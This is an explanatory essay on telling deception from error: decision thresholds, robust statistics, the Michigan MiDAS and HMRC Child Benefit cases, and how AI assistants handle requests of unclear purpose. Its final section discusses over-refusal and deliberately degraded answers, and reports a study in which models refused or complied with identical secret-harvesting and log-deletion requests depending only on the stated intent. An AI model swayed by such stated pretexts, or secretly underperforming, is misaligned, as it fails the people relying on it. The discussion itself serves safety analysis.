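| No check is possible | Below 83% | – | Above 83% | Accept | Accept |

A better estimate of the motive is therefore useful in the second and third cases, where the office would respond differently at 14% than at 47%. In the other cases, the office would respond the same way at either probability.

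The rows with three ranges have the same structure as a rule for doctors. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculate two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one. She should test only if it is between the two, where the result could change her decision.

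Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this method recommends too little testing when a doctor treats a graded test result as a simple pass or fail. In the colour test, for example, suppose 5% of the people who take it are deceivers, who choose correctly 40% of the time, and the office penalises someone only if the probability of deception is above 96%. If the office records only whether someone scored 41 or less, a failure raises that probability to just over 40%, so the test could never lead to a penalty. But a score of 29 raises it to 97%. Few deceivers score that low, but the test can change the decision if the office looks at the actual score.

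### Which responses need a finding of intent

An office can give an input less weight because it is unreliable, correct it because a better record exists, or verify it because the answer might change a payment. All three are justified whether the person lied or made a mistake. The office can also explain each one without accusing the person of anything.

A penalty requires a finding of intent because it punishes a person for something she chose to do. Excluding someone from a service usually requires one too, because it relies on a prediction that she will mislead the service again. A claimant who misread a question will probably answer it correctly once someone explains it, while a deceiver may look for another way to get the money. Their first answers may be identical, so a prediction based only on the error would be the same for both.

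Some exclusions need only evidence of unreliability. An employer can stop using a labeller whose labels carry no information, as Raykar and Yu's procedure did with 11 people. The employer does not need to decide whether the labeller was careless or malicious. But the employer is only declining to buy more labels, while an office that excludes a claimant may be taking away money she is entitled to.

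What an office calls a check can also amount to a penalty. The Department for Work and Pensions stops a claimant's benefit when she doesn't send the evidence it asked for. This may harm an honest person who has lost her bank statements as much as a fine would. With the losses in the table, a check that stops payment isn't worthwhile until deception is 78% probable, so an office should keep paying at 47%. It should also write "savings figure unconfirmed" in the claimant's file, which records what happened, rather than "suspected fraud", which may lead the next official to treat an unanswered question as evidence of intent.

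### Declining to classify

A classifier can also leave an input unlabelled without rejecting the input itself. Researchers call this a *reject option*. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when to use it. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one, and c for declining to label. *Chow's rule* is to decline whenever noise and deception each have a probability of at least c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where c is 0.2. The classifier should use one label if its probability is above 80%, the other if that probability is below 20%, and no label in between. The probability doesn't have to be exact, since 88% and 96% lead to the same label. Under this rule, an office would class the user at 14% as not deceptive and leave the man at 47% unclassified. The office could still ask both for a document.

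Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that declining makes sense only if its loss is below 0.5, because labelling by coin toss would give an expected loss of 0.5 when each mistake has a loss of 1. When some mistakes are worse than others, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, which is to decline whenever the best available answer has a higher expected loss than declining. Suppose the office can accept or penalise, with the losses in the first table, or refer the case to a specialist, with a loss of 5. It should refer cases where the probability of deception is between 37.5% and 90%. That range lies mostly above 50% because penalising an honest person is the worst mistake.

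Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against it when a program has only estimated them from data. A better method is to try different cut-offs on cases with known answers and choose the one with the lowest total loss. A single cut-off may also not suit everyone, because a program can be more accurate for some groups than others.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish inputs that fit two labels about equally well from inputs unlike anything in the training data. A broken sensor or someone trying to fool the program can produce an input of the second kind, and the program can set it aside without identifying the cause. However, many programs learn only where the boundary between two labels lies, and they may assign a label with very high confidence to an input far from anything in their training data. These programs need a separate test for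 unfamiliar inputs.

### Limiting the damage from bad inputs

Sometimes an office wants one figure from many people's reports and doesn't need to classify any of the reports. Suppose it asks ten visitors how many minutes they waited, and their honest answers would be 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22. Some visitors report 200 instead, because they typed an extra zero or because they want the office to look bad. In the table, the 200s replace the highest honest answers first. The *trimmed mean* here is the average after dropping the highest and lowest reports, and the *median* is the middle value.

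| Reports of 200 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 of 10 | 37.8 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 of 10 | 55.7 | 42.4 | 20 |
| 4 of 10 | 91.6 | 87.3 | 20 |
| 5 of 10 | 109.6 | 109.8 | 110 |

Statisticians call the smallest share of bad inputs that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong its *breakdown point*. A single bad report can make the mean arbitrarily wrong, however many good ones there are. A trimmed mean that drops 10% of the reports from each end can tolerate 10% bad reports but not 20%. The median can tolerate bad reports as long as they make up less than half the total.

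The usual model of this problem comes from Peter Huber. In it, a share ε of the inputs is bad:

**distribution of all inputs = (1 − ε) × distribution of good inputs + ε × any distribution at all**

"Any distribution" includes both accidental errors and lies, so an office can limit the damage without knowing which it has. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, a reprint of his 1964 paper) develops estimates that fall between the mean and the median. Ordinary differences affect these estimates much as they affect the mean, but extreme values have limited influence.

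The median and Huber's estimate limit the damage from bad reports but don't remove it. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that both can stay wrong however many reports arrive, if the bad ones all err in the same direction. Suppose honest reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If 20% of all reports are far too high, the median is about 1.6 minutes too high. At 40% the error is 4.8 minutes, and at 49% it is about 10. The median in the small table stayed at exactly 20 only because several honest visitors gave that answer. Deceivers usually want to push a figure in one direction, and many honest misunderstandings also shift it in one direction.

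Klooster and Nielsen found that another method, Tukey's estimator, does better because it gives no weight to values beyond a certain distance. With enough reports, it can recover the right answer when the bad ones lie far from the good ones. A deceiver who reports 30 minutes instead of 200 may be too close to the honest reports for this to work. The method also requires an estimate of how much the honest reports vary, and bad reports distort the standard estimates of that too. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) says that researchers have paid much less attention to margins of error for contaminated data than to the estimates themselves.

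To decide how much to trim, the office needs some idea of what share of inputs is bad. The trimmed mean in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) takes that share as a setting. Diochnos explains that many programs that learn from noisy labels also need an upper limit on the noise rate. When the noise is random, they can estimate this limit from a separate set of examples.

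*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) studies the equivalent of nasty noise, in which a deceiver can choose which inputs to corrupt. Huber's model doesn't allow that choice. If the deceiver replaces the lowest 20% of the waiting times with very high ones, the median rises by 2.6 minutes, compared with 1.6 in Huber's model. The median is still usable, but an office that expects this kind of attack should allow for a larger error.

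Robust methods can also hide honest reports of unusual experiences. A visitor may really have waited 200 minutes because the office lost her file. The median estimates a typical wait well, but the office should still read her report.

### The cost of treating everyone alike

If an office only checks and corrects, a deceiver loses nothing by trying again. The first table leaves this out because it covers a single input. Suppose a deceiver who escapes a penalty will make 30 more attempts, and catching each one adds a loss of 2 for the office. Checking him instead of penalizing him then leads to a total loss of 62, including the current check. The threshold for a penalty falls from 96% to 44%, so the man at 47% would now be above it.

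This is a good reason to care about motive when people return often and penalties stop them. But the calculation assumes that the office learns nothing from later attempts. Each one gives it new evidence, such as whether the person repeats an error that someone has explained to him. Meanwhile, the office can check his claims more often because they have been unreliable, without concluding that he lied. If it waits for this evidence, it has to do a few more checks but is less likely to punish an honest person.

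Checking everyone has the opposite problem, because nearly all the burden falls on honest people. In the service with 10,000 users, 80 of the 100 deceivers and 495 of the other users contradict themselves. Suppose those 495 contradictions are noise and the other honest users gave correct information, so that accepting it carries no loss. Each check carries a loss of 1 for an honest user and 2 for a deceiver, as before.

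| Policy | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,990 |
| Check everyone | 10,100 |
| Check only people who contradict themselves | 855 |

Checking every user is by far the worst policy, even though each check adds little to the total loss. The best policy misses 20 deceivers, whose false input causes a loss of 200. Checking a small random sample of the users it otherwise leaves unchecked would show whether the number of missed deceivers was growing.

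### When people know the rule

People may change what they submit once they know how a classifier works. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose its pupils, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming* and describe it as neither dishonest nor against the rules. The parents' answer is true, since they own the books. But if they want the school to believe that they are a family of readers, they are misleading it with a true statement, as Mary did when she talked about Valentino's illness. The school doesn't need to settle whether this is deception, because in either case the number of books no longer predicts what it used to.

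The paper models the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and refusal −1, so he will change his features if this gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their *original* features, so it needs a rule that still works after people respond to it.

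*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) includes a simple case in which people with a score of 50 or more qualify. Suppose anyone can raise their score by up to two points and will do so to get accepted. If the published cut-off is 50, people whose true score is 48 or 49 will get in. If it is 52, only people whose true score is at least 50 can reach it, so every decision is correct. However, qualified people who score 50 or 51 then have to spend money or effort to get accepted, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't reflect that burden.

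Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends only on how much more the new features cost than the old ones, as with buying books. They proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable.

They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which earlier researchers had labelled as spam. A spammer can easily add words to a message, but removing a link or a phone number may defeat its purpose. The method therefore relied on features that were hard for spammers to change. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers altered their reviews only slightly to avoid detection and the assumptions about how hard each feature was to change were partly wrong. But the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead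 of observing them, and real spammers might find changes that the calculation left out.

The same thing can happen to evidence of deception. In an earlier example, reporting savings just under the limit multiplied the odds of deception by ten. If the office announces that it checks everyone within £500 of the limit, liars will report savings £600 below it, and the likelihood ratio will fall sharply. A rule that compares reported savings with bank records is safer to publish, because a claimant can't change the bank's records by filling in the form differently.

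Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable solution. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to infer the rule from what happened to others. Secrecy may favour people with well-informed friends. If the cut-off is 52, a qualified person who scores 50 and knows no past applicants may not realise she has to raise her score, in which case the classifier will refuse her.

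## Two governments that read discrepancies as fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people who had received unemployment benefits had committed fraud, often without staff looking at the evidence. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying Child Benefit to thousands of parents because flight records suggested that they had left the country. Both authorities later reversed most of these decisions.

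### How Michigan turned a mismatch into intent

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with other records, such as the wages their employers reported. Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016) describes the case of Theresa Martin, who worked part-time while claiming benefits and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the figures didn't match. MiDAS classed this as fraud, and the state demanded $9,000 from her, although she had collected $2,000 in benefits. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, she would have reported $150 for both, and someone hiding her earnings would have no reason to report too much for the first week.

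Many mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread each total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. Averaging her $6,500 over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so eight honest reports look false. They also look like a persistent pattern in her favour, although all eight contradictions come from a single mistake by the agency. Anyone who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest would produce the same kind of mismatch, whether or not they had lied about their earnings, so among such people its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

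Sometimes the evidence that would have cleared a claimant never reached the program. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS could not read documents the agency had scanned into a separate filing system. One man faxed his form to the agency and still received a fraud finding, which a judge reversed.

To call a mismatch fraud, the agency also needed some evidence of intent, so it sent claimants a form with two questions. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the state Auditor General's account of how the agency used the answers. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and the agency treated "yes" as an admission. The second was why she thought she was entitled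 to benefits, with a list of reasons to choose from. If she answered "no" to the first question but ticked one of three certain reasons, the agency still found that she had intended to mislead it. The auditors thought that some of these answers proved intent but that others might not. One of the others was needing the money, which is true of nearly everyone who has lost a job.

Not replying also counted as fraud. Of the 60 findings the auditors examined, 46 concerned 22 people who had not answered. The agency had not warned these people that it would treat silence as intent. It also sent many notices to online accounts that claimants had little reason to check once their benefits had ended, so an honest person could easily miss one. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

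Some of the people the agency pursued had deceived it. Gerdes describes Barrid Green, who received benefits for 102 weeks and kept certifying that he wasn't working while he worked part-time for the City of Grand Rapids. At trial in bankruptcy court, Green said that an agency representative had told him to report this way. The judge didn't believe him, because he couldn't identify the representative and hadn't mentioned the advice when the agency first questioned him. The judge also refused to treat the agency's finding of fraud as settled, and decided the question on the evidence at trial.

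### What Michigan's review found

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported on a review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made on its own and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the total at 43,928 reversals.

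The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented many mistakes. It doesn't show how many, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators also made many mistakes of their own, perhaps because they relied on the same faulty records. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traces 72% of the first 6,872 reversals in this group to averaged wages, which an investigator can't check independently by looking at the same averages again.

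A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed findings that depended on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and it often had difficulty getting them. Some of these claimants may have concealed earnings, though nobody could now prove it. A finding that the agency upheld could also be wrong, because the agency was reviewing its own decisions and some of its records were missing.

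According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS was often right that a payment was wrong, and its worst mistake was inferring intent to commit fraud. The agency could have judged the payment and the intent separately from the start, as it later did with Terri Sims. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reports that the agency withdrew its fraud finding and a demand for about $27,000, but still wanted back the $6,800 she had received, because it disputed her reason for leaving her job.

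### Where the 93% came from

People often quote a different figure, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 22,427 findings and decided that 20,965 were not fraud. The interim report shows that the 2016 review covered only findings that the computer had made alone.

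| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed cases that the agency took back, by September 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Part of the computer-only findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-only findings without an appeal, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings an investigator also saw, without an appeal, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both of the 2017 groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

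The 93% and 85% figures are compatible. If all the cases in the 2016 review were among the 40,195, and the agency kept its decisions on them, it must have reversed about 74% of the rest. The cases in the 2016 review were evidently not typical. The appealed cases in the top row are even less likely to be typical, since people who knew they were innocent had more reason to appeal.

Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* mistakenly applies the 93% error rate to all of the more than 60,000 fraud determinations that MiDAS issued, which would mean about 56,000 errors. The full review reversed about 44,000, or 70%. That rate is still terrible for a process that imposed penalties, and even the findings that an investigator had seen were far less reliable than the 96% required by the invented table of losses.

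In a court agreement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to match wages to particular weeks, send fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delay collecting money while an appeal was pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The legislature later cut the penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another lawsuit. About 3,000 people will share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

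### What flight records could and could not show

Child Benefit is a weekly payment to people bringing up children in the United Kingdom. Parents who move abroad usually lose their right to it. HMRC relies on them to report the move, because it may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find people who hadn't reported a move.

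The records came mainly from details that airlines collect before a flight, so they could include people who never boarded. The search also covered only flights. Someone who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned, as did someone who flew out of Northern Ireland, flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

HMRC knew that these records could not establish where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that these people still had jobs in Britain. This independent check cannot clear the self-employed. Staff dropped 527 people because of the PAYE check and another 79 for other reasons, such as death. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining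 3,656 and suspended their payments immediately. It found that 61% of them were ineligible.

When HMRC extended the programme in August 2025, it moved the employment check to the end of the process because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It also began sending people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The search covered absences over the past five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, it investigated some parents over absences that had ended before their child was born.

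By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people and asked them to prove they lived in Britain. It then brought back a simpler version of the employment check, which cleared 5,327 of them. Under the pilot's procedure, staff would probably have removed many of these people from the list before stopping their payments.

HMRC had no direct measure of how the programme was affecting claimants. It pointed out that complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen. But the people under investigation were only about 0.3% of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit, so even a large increase in their complaints might not have shown in the total. Their calls did reveal the problem, rising from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 19% in early November.

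### Why fewer people turned out to be ineligible

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the first rollout, using the position in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

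Moving the employment check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both totals include the people the check cleared. Without them, the ineligible share still falls, from 61% to 49%. The move did expose more eligible people to suspension.

HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, after the problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably made it easier to pass. HMRC also says the later employment check was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant. If so, some of the people it counted as eligible may not have been. The five-year search may also have brought in more people who had gone abroad and long since come home. Because the two percentages reflect different standards of proof and different groups of people, they don't show how much worse the targeting became.

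### HMRC's defence and the redesign

HMRC says that staff, not a computer, decided whether to suspend each person's payments. It argues that the high rate of ineligibility in the pilot justified suspending payments immediately. It expected eligible people to face only a little extra paperwork, which it thought better than asking every family to reconfirm its claim. It restored eligible people's payments in full and, by April 2026, had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

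The pilot's results are a weak argument for immediate suspension, since 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them. To avoid troubling every family, HMRC could have questioned only the people on its list and kept paying them during its checks. The low compensation bill is a poor measure of the harm, because people had to show loss or distress, and many may not have applied.

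HMRC says the programme's first rollout saved £60 million, although it had originally expected £128 million in the first year. It had projected from the pilot that the programme would save £366 million over five years and return about £14 for every £1 spent. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), accepted in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had made errors and said he now expected the savings to be lower than the government had estimated in 2024.

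HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week. It now checks employment first, and its search includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. People have a month to reply before it suspends their payments, and those who still don't reply have another month before it decides. The forms are much shorter, and claimants no longer need letters from a school or doctor.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This may mean that the new checks select people better, but more than four fifths of the enquiries were still open, and the closed ones may not be typical.

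### Results that arrive in a misleading order

The first rollout shows how far early results can be from the final ones. Marks gives the running totals:

| By | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
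| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC could clear a person as soon as it found an employment record or she phoned, but it had to give people time to send evidence before declaring them ineligible. In November, it had also just allowed everyone an extra four weeks. Eligible people therefore left the list first, and someone could have wrongly concluded at that point that the flight records were wrong about 92% of the people they had identified. About 70% of the 12,000 people whose cases were still open in November turned out to be ineligible.

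An honest estimate in November would have included the open cases. If all 12,000 had been eligible, the final share of ineligible people would have been 4%, and if none had been, 55%. That range is too wide to be very useful, but it contains the eventual answer, unlike any margin of error based only on the closed cases. A better method would have been to choose a few hundred cases at random at the start and settle all of them quickly, whatever their likely outcome.

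A program that learned from the closed cases in November would have had the same problem. It would have treated the features of people who are easy to clear, such as an ordinary job, as typical of everyone on the list.

Between February and July, the number of people HMRC counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300, partly because some of them asked HMRC to reconsider their closed cases and sent more evidence. HMRC also ends the payments of people who never reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who gave up or never saw the letter.

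### When the same flag means different things

HMRC investigated 826 people in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible. Only 10% were ineligible, compared with about 40% of those it investigated elsewhere. An official who knew only the overall figure of 39% would have overestimated the chance that a Northern Irish parent on the list was ineligible by a factor of about four.

This gap could have arisen because fewer people in Northern Ireland were claiming from abroad, or because eligible people there were more likely to end up on the list. The second explanation fits what happened next. Once HMRC had removed people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland, Northern Irish claimants who had travelled elsewhere were found to be ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the country, according to the National Audit Office. The list had wrongly included people who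 came home by a route that the flight records did not cover.

HMRC could therefore fix the problem by accounting for the route, without applying a different standard to everyone in Northern Ireland. Similarly, in Michigan, a mismatch in weekly wages was weaker evidence of fraud for people whose employers paid them every two weeks.

The gap would have been hard to see in the pilot. Northern Ireland supplied about 3.5% of the enquiries in the first rollout. If its share of the pilot was similar, only about 145 of the 4,183 people were from there, too few to change the average much. HMRC would have had to look at these people's results separately.

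### Ineligible does not mean deceptive

The 39% is the share of people who were not entitled to Child Benefit, whether or not they lied to get it. Some may have hidden a move abroad to keep the money, while others may have forgotten to report it or not known they had to. The National Audit Office describes the ineligible claims as "fraudulent or incorrect" and does not separate the two. Yet one of HMRC's performance measures in the pilot was the percentage of enquiries that ended as "confirmed fraudulent cases".

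Flight records can't separate these groups, because a parent who conceals a move and one who forgets to report it leave the same record. What the parent told HMRC afterwards would be better evidence. A parent who wrote from Spain that she still lived in Leeds would be much harder to excuse than one who wrote nothing. If HMRC trained a program on the outcomes of its enquiries, the program might become good at finding people who are no longer entitled to the benefit, but it would have no examples to learn from about which of them had lied.

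## How AI assistants treat requests whose purpose is unclear

HMRC could look for a parent in employment records when her flights raised a doubt. An AI assistant usually has only the user's message, perhaps some earlier conversation, and any instructions from the business that runs the service. If a user says she is a nurse, the assistant can't confirm it with the hospital. It can ask why she wants to know, but it can't check her answer either.

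Often the only doubt is about what the user wants. Someone who asks an assistant to edit code "so the tests don't fail" probably wants code that works, but the request could also mean a trick that just makes the tests pass. In other cases the request is clear but its purpose isn't. A shopkeeper and a thief could use the same words to ask which shoplifting methods are common. Their messages are then ambiguous input, and studying the text more closely won't reveal the purpose.

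### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. By default, Claude should treat a user as a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted adult member of the public. The document warns against assuming bad intent unnecessarily, refusing because of very unlikely harms, and judging a request by its superficial features. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but not more than it needs to on simple tasks.

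Claude should refuse requests from a person who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. It should also withhold content that would give real help to people trying to cause great loss of life, even if the user probably wants it for a legitimate reason such as vaccine research. Only the first refusal depends on evidence about the user.

Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping fully. Askell and colleagues rule out secretly giving a worse answer. This protects honest users whom the model has misjudged, because they know to look elsewhere when they might otherwise rely on a deliberately poor answer.

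OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, gives the example of a user who says he runs a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some common methods instead of refusing. OpenAI accepted that a thief might misuse this advice, and left such cases to its usage policies, under which it can act against a user's account. In the later *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked models to consider which of their actions depended on an assumption about the user's intent, and to check with the user when appropriate.

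OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the plausible meanings, ask for clarification if necessary, or offer a safer alternative.

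Both documents describe what the companies intend, but the models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### One answer for everyone who sends the message

An assistant that receives the same message from a shopkeeper and a thief, and knows nothing else about either, will treat them alike. It is therefore choosing a policy for everyone who sends that message. Anthropic recommends imagining the whole range of people who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall.

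The calculation is an expected loss taken over a crowd of senders. Let p be the share of senders who would use the answer to do harm, b the benefit of the answer to each of the others, and h the extra harm that each harmful sender would do with it. Harm that the person could have done just as easily with a library book doesn't count towards h. Refusing has a value of zero, so:

**average value of answering = (1 − p) × b − p × h**

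**share of harmful senders at which answering stops being worthwhile = b / (b + h)**

The table compares two requests, each sent by a million people. All the figures are invented.

| | Common shoplifting methods | Detailed help with making a virus more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful senders | 50,000 (5%) | 1 |
| Benefit to each other sender | 1 | 10 |
| Extra harm by each harmful sender | 2 | 100 million |
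| Total benefit | 950,000 | about 10 million |
| Total extra harm | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Better policy | Answer | Refuse |
| Answering is worthwhile if harmful senders are below | 1 in 3 | about 1 in 10 million |

The assistant should refuse the question that attracts a single dangerous person, even though it should answer the one that attracts 50,000 thieves. The refusal is almost no evidence about the user, who is 99.9999% likely to be honest. The assistant should therefore not record her as a suspect or word the refusal as an accusation.

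The same arithmetic shows how much an unverified claim can matter. Suppose the user adds that he runs a shop. Even if a fifth of the people who write this are lying, the share of harmful senders is below one third, so the assistant should answer and doesn't have to decide whether it believes him. Suppose instead that someone who asks about the virus adds that she is a vaccine researcher. If the claim made a harmful purpose ten times less likely, the share would fall from one in a million to one in ten million, which is only just low enough for the expected benefit of answering to equal the expected harm. The claim is probably much weaker evidence, because a dangerous person can type it as easily as a researcher can.

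A user who says they mean to hurt someone is making a claim against their own interest. Few people who want help with an innocent task do this, so the statement has a high likelihood ratio for harmful intent. This supports Anthropic's rule about people who have clearly shown an intention to harm, although some people who say this will be joking or writing fiction.

Nobody has measured most of the quantities this method uses, which is its weak point. This hardly matters for the shoplifting question, since the answer stays the same if the harm is five times as large. For the virus, the decision depends on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm, and both are guesses. If the true share of harmful senders were one in 100 million, the policy in the table would deny useful help to a great many researchers for too little protection. A company can help more of these researchers by giving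 verified ones access through a separate service, where the group of senders is different.

### Judging the answer instead of the sender

The table lists only two responses, but an assistant can also give a partial answer. Suppose a general explanation of how laboratories develop vaccines would be worth 6 units to each honest sender and would let the harmful sender do 1 million units of extra harm. Its total value would be about 6 million minus 1 million, or 5 million, which is better than refusing.

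OpenAI trains its models to try to be as useful as they can while leaving out details that would enable harm, an approach it calls *safe completion*. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues described it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier training had mostly taught models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. Safe completion focuses mainly on what someone could do with the answer.

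Judging the draft answer is more practical than judging the user's motive, because a model can inspect its draft but can't observe the motive. It also makes a mistake about the motive less harmful, since an honest user still gets some help and a dishonest one doesn't get the most dangerous part. The user's likely purpose still matters, because almost any useful answer could help somebody do harm, and how much risk is tolerable depends on how many users would misuse it.

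The security company Irregular proposes a stricter separation for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two prompts that asked for identical actions, searching a system for stored passwords and similar secrets and deleting its logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, purely because the stated intent differed.

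Irregular's experts therefore ignored stated intent when they labelled requests, and rated each one low, moderate or high on five questions:

1. How much of an attack would the model carry out if it complied fully?
2. How much harm could follow if the user did mean to attack?
3. How much expertise would the answer supply?
4. How much would it improve the user's defences?
5. How often do legitimate users ask for this?

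A company can turn the ratings into a rule, such as a very restrictive one that permits a request only if its possible harm is low and its benefit to defence is at least moderate. The experts rated the request about secrets and logs as moderate in possible harm and limited in defensive benefit, so an assistant following this rule would refuse it whatever reason the user gave. Irregular presents the rule only as an illustration and admits that it would also block a lot of useful defensive work.

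The fifth question again concerns the sender, though only slightly. Irregular treats a request's rarity among legitimate users as only a weak sign of malice. This is sensible because attackers may make the same request even less often.

### Testing models on matched requests

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models take account of intent by varying the purpose of a request while holding the task fixed. If the harmful requests were also more technical than the harmless ones, models might be reacting to that difference instead. For each of 115 tasks, the test includes a benign request, a malicious one, a *dual-use* one that could plausibly serve either purpose, and four rewordings of the dual-use request, for a total of 805 prompts.

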